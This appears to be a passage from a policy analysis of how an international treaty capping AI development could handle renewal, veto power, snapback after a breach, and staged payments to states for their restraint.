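| Continue unless all agree to end it | The cap stays | Any state can block its removal | States that benefit from the cap |
| Continue unless one objects | The cap stays if nobody objects in time | Any state can end the cap by objecting | States that want to keep the cap |
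| Old limits return after a breach | The lower cap returns | Any accuser can block the higher cap | The accuser, unless the right to accuse expires |

Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties* that treaty exit clauses let states act either alone or all together. The same choice determines who holds the veto at renewal.

Under Finke's proposal, the cap lapses unless all ten states renew it, so a state that wants to race only has to stall until December 31. Even a state that wants to keep the cap can threaten to let it lapse unless the others offer it more. Any of the ten governments can try this, and one of them may misjudge how much the others will concede.

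If the cap continues until all agree to end it, the state most afraid of AI, or furthest behind, decides how long everyone waits. Suppose that by 2031 researchers have developed reliable methods of control and nine of the ten member states want to resume development. The tenth could refuse until the others agreed to share their technology. A short notice period for withdrawal would limit what it could demand, because the nine could soon leave, but would also let a state that wanted to race leave just as quickly.

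The cap could also continue unless a state objects. Any state could still end it alone, as it could if renewal required every state's agreement, but it would have to object openly rather than just let the talks drag on. Busy or divided governments would tend to leave the cap in place, whereas if renewal needed ten signatures, their inaction would end it.

The deadline for objecting determines how much warning other states get. If a state could object as late as December 30, the others would have almost none. If it had to object by the end of 2029, they would have two years to make a better offer or prepare for a race, as the other navies did after Japan gave notice in 1934. But the earlier deadline would also force governments to decide with two years' less evidence about the danger.

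The automatic return of old limits, called snapback in the Iran deal, covers breaches but not what happens when a term ends. Suppose the ten states agree in 2031 to raise the cap tenfold, and China accuses the United States of exceeding the new limit in 2033. The old cap would return after 30 days unless the parties voted to keep the higher one. China could veto that decision, and the United States could not use its own veto to stop the old cap from returning.

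This default makes it safer to loosen the limits, because no state has to persuade the accused to tighten them again. It also has weaknesses that matter more for AI than for sanctions. Lowering the cap would not undo models already trained, so the treaty would also have to restrict their use. A state that had fallen behind could make a false accusation to stop its rivals, which is a reason to require some evidence from inspectors before the limits return. The right to trigger that return should last as long as the limits themselves, since a state accused of cheating could otherwise stall until the right expired. The Europeans restored UN sanctions on Iran only weeks before their right to do so was due to end.

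Majority voting, as in the NPT, would take the veto away from any single state. It would work well against a small state that held out for a better offer. But eight votes could not keep the United States or China in an agreement it had decided to leave, and if either left, the other would have little reason to stay.

### Paying for restraint as states deliver it

States that join an AI agreement mainly to receive benefits should get them in stages over the term. A state that receives everything at the start loses nothing by leaving in the second year. If it receives benefits each year in return for that year's restraint, it can still leave when the term ends, but by then the other states will have received all the restraint they provided benefits for.

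Equal yearly payments would still come too early, because a state gives up more each year as the chance grows that it could otherwise have had AGI. Suppose the other signatories pay a state $10 billion for a five-year cap, and the median forecast for AGI is 12 years away. In the earlier model, in which progress is stored until the limits end, about 4% of the state's total loss falls in the first year, 13% in the second, 20% in the third, 28% in the fourth and 35% in the fifth.

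With equal annual payments of $2 billion, the state would have received $4 billion after two years but borne only $1.7 billion of the cost, and it could leave with the difference. Payments that matched the cost would rise from $0.4 billion in the first year to $3.5 billion in the last. If the hazard of AGI rises over time, almost half the money should come in the final year.

Late payments create the opposite risk, that the paying states will refuse to pay once they have had most of the restraint they wanted. To reduce this risk, they could deposit the full $10 billion with a neutral institution at the start. The institution would release each year's share when inspectors confirmed that the recipient state had complied, and return the rest if the recipient left the agreement.

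The form of the benefit matters as much as the date. A country can easily supply access to AI models in its own data centers year by year and cut it off, but algorithms, model weights and chips are hard or impossible to take back. Friedman recommends starting with reversible concessions. Plan A does not fully meet that standard, because it would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and China would keep what it had learned if the deal collapsed.

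The main benefit to the United States and China would be each other's restraint, which neither could receive in advance and which would last only while both complied. The timing of benefits therefore matters most for the other signatories.
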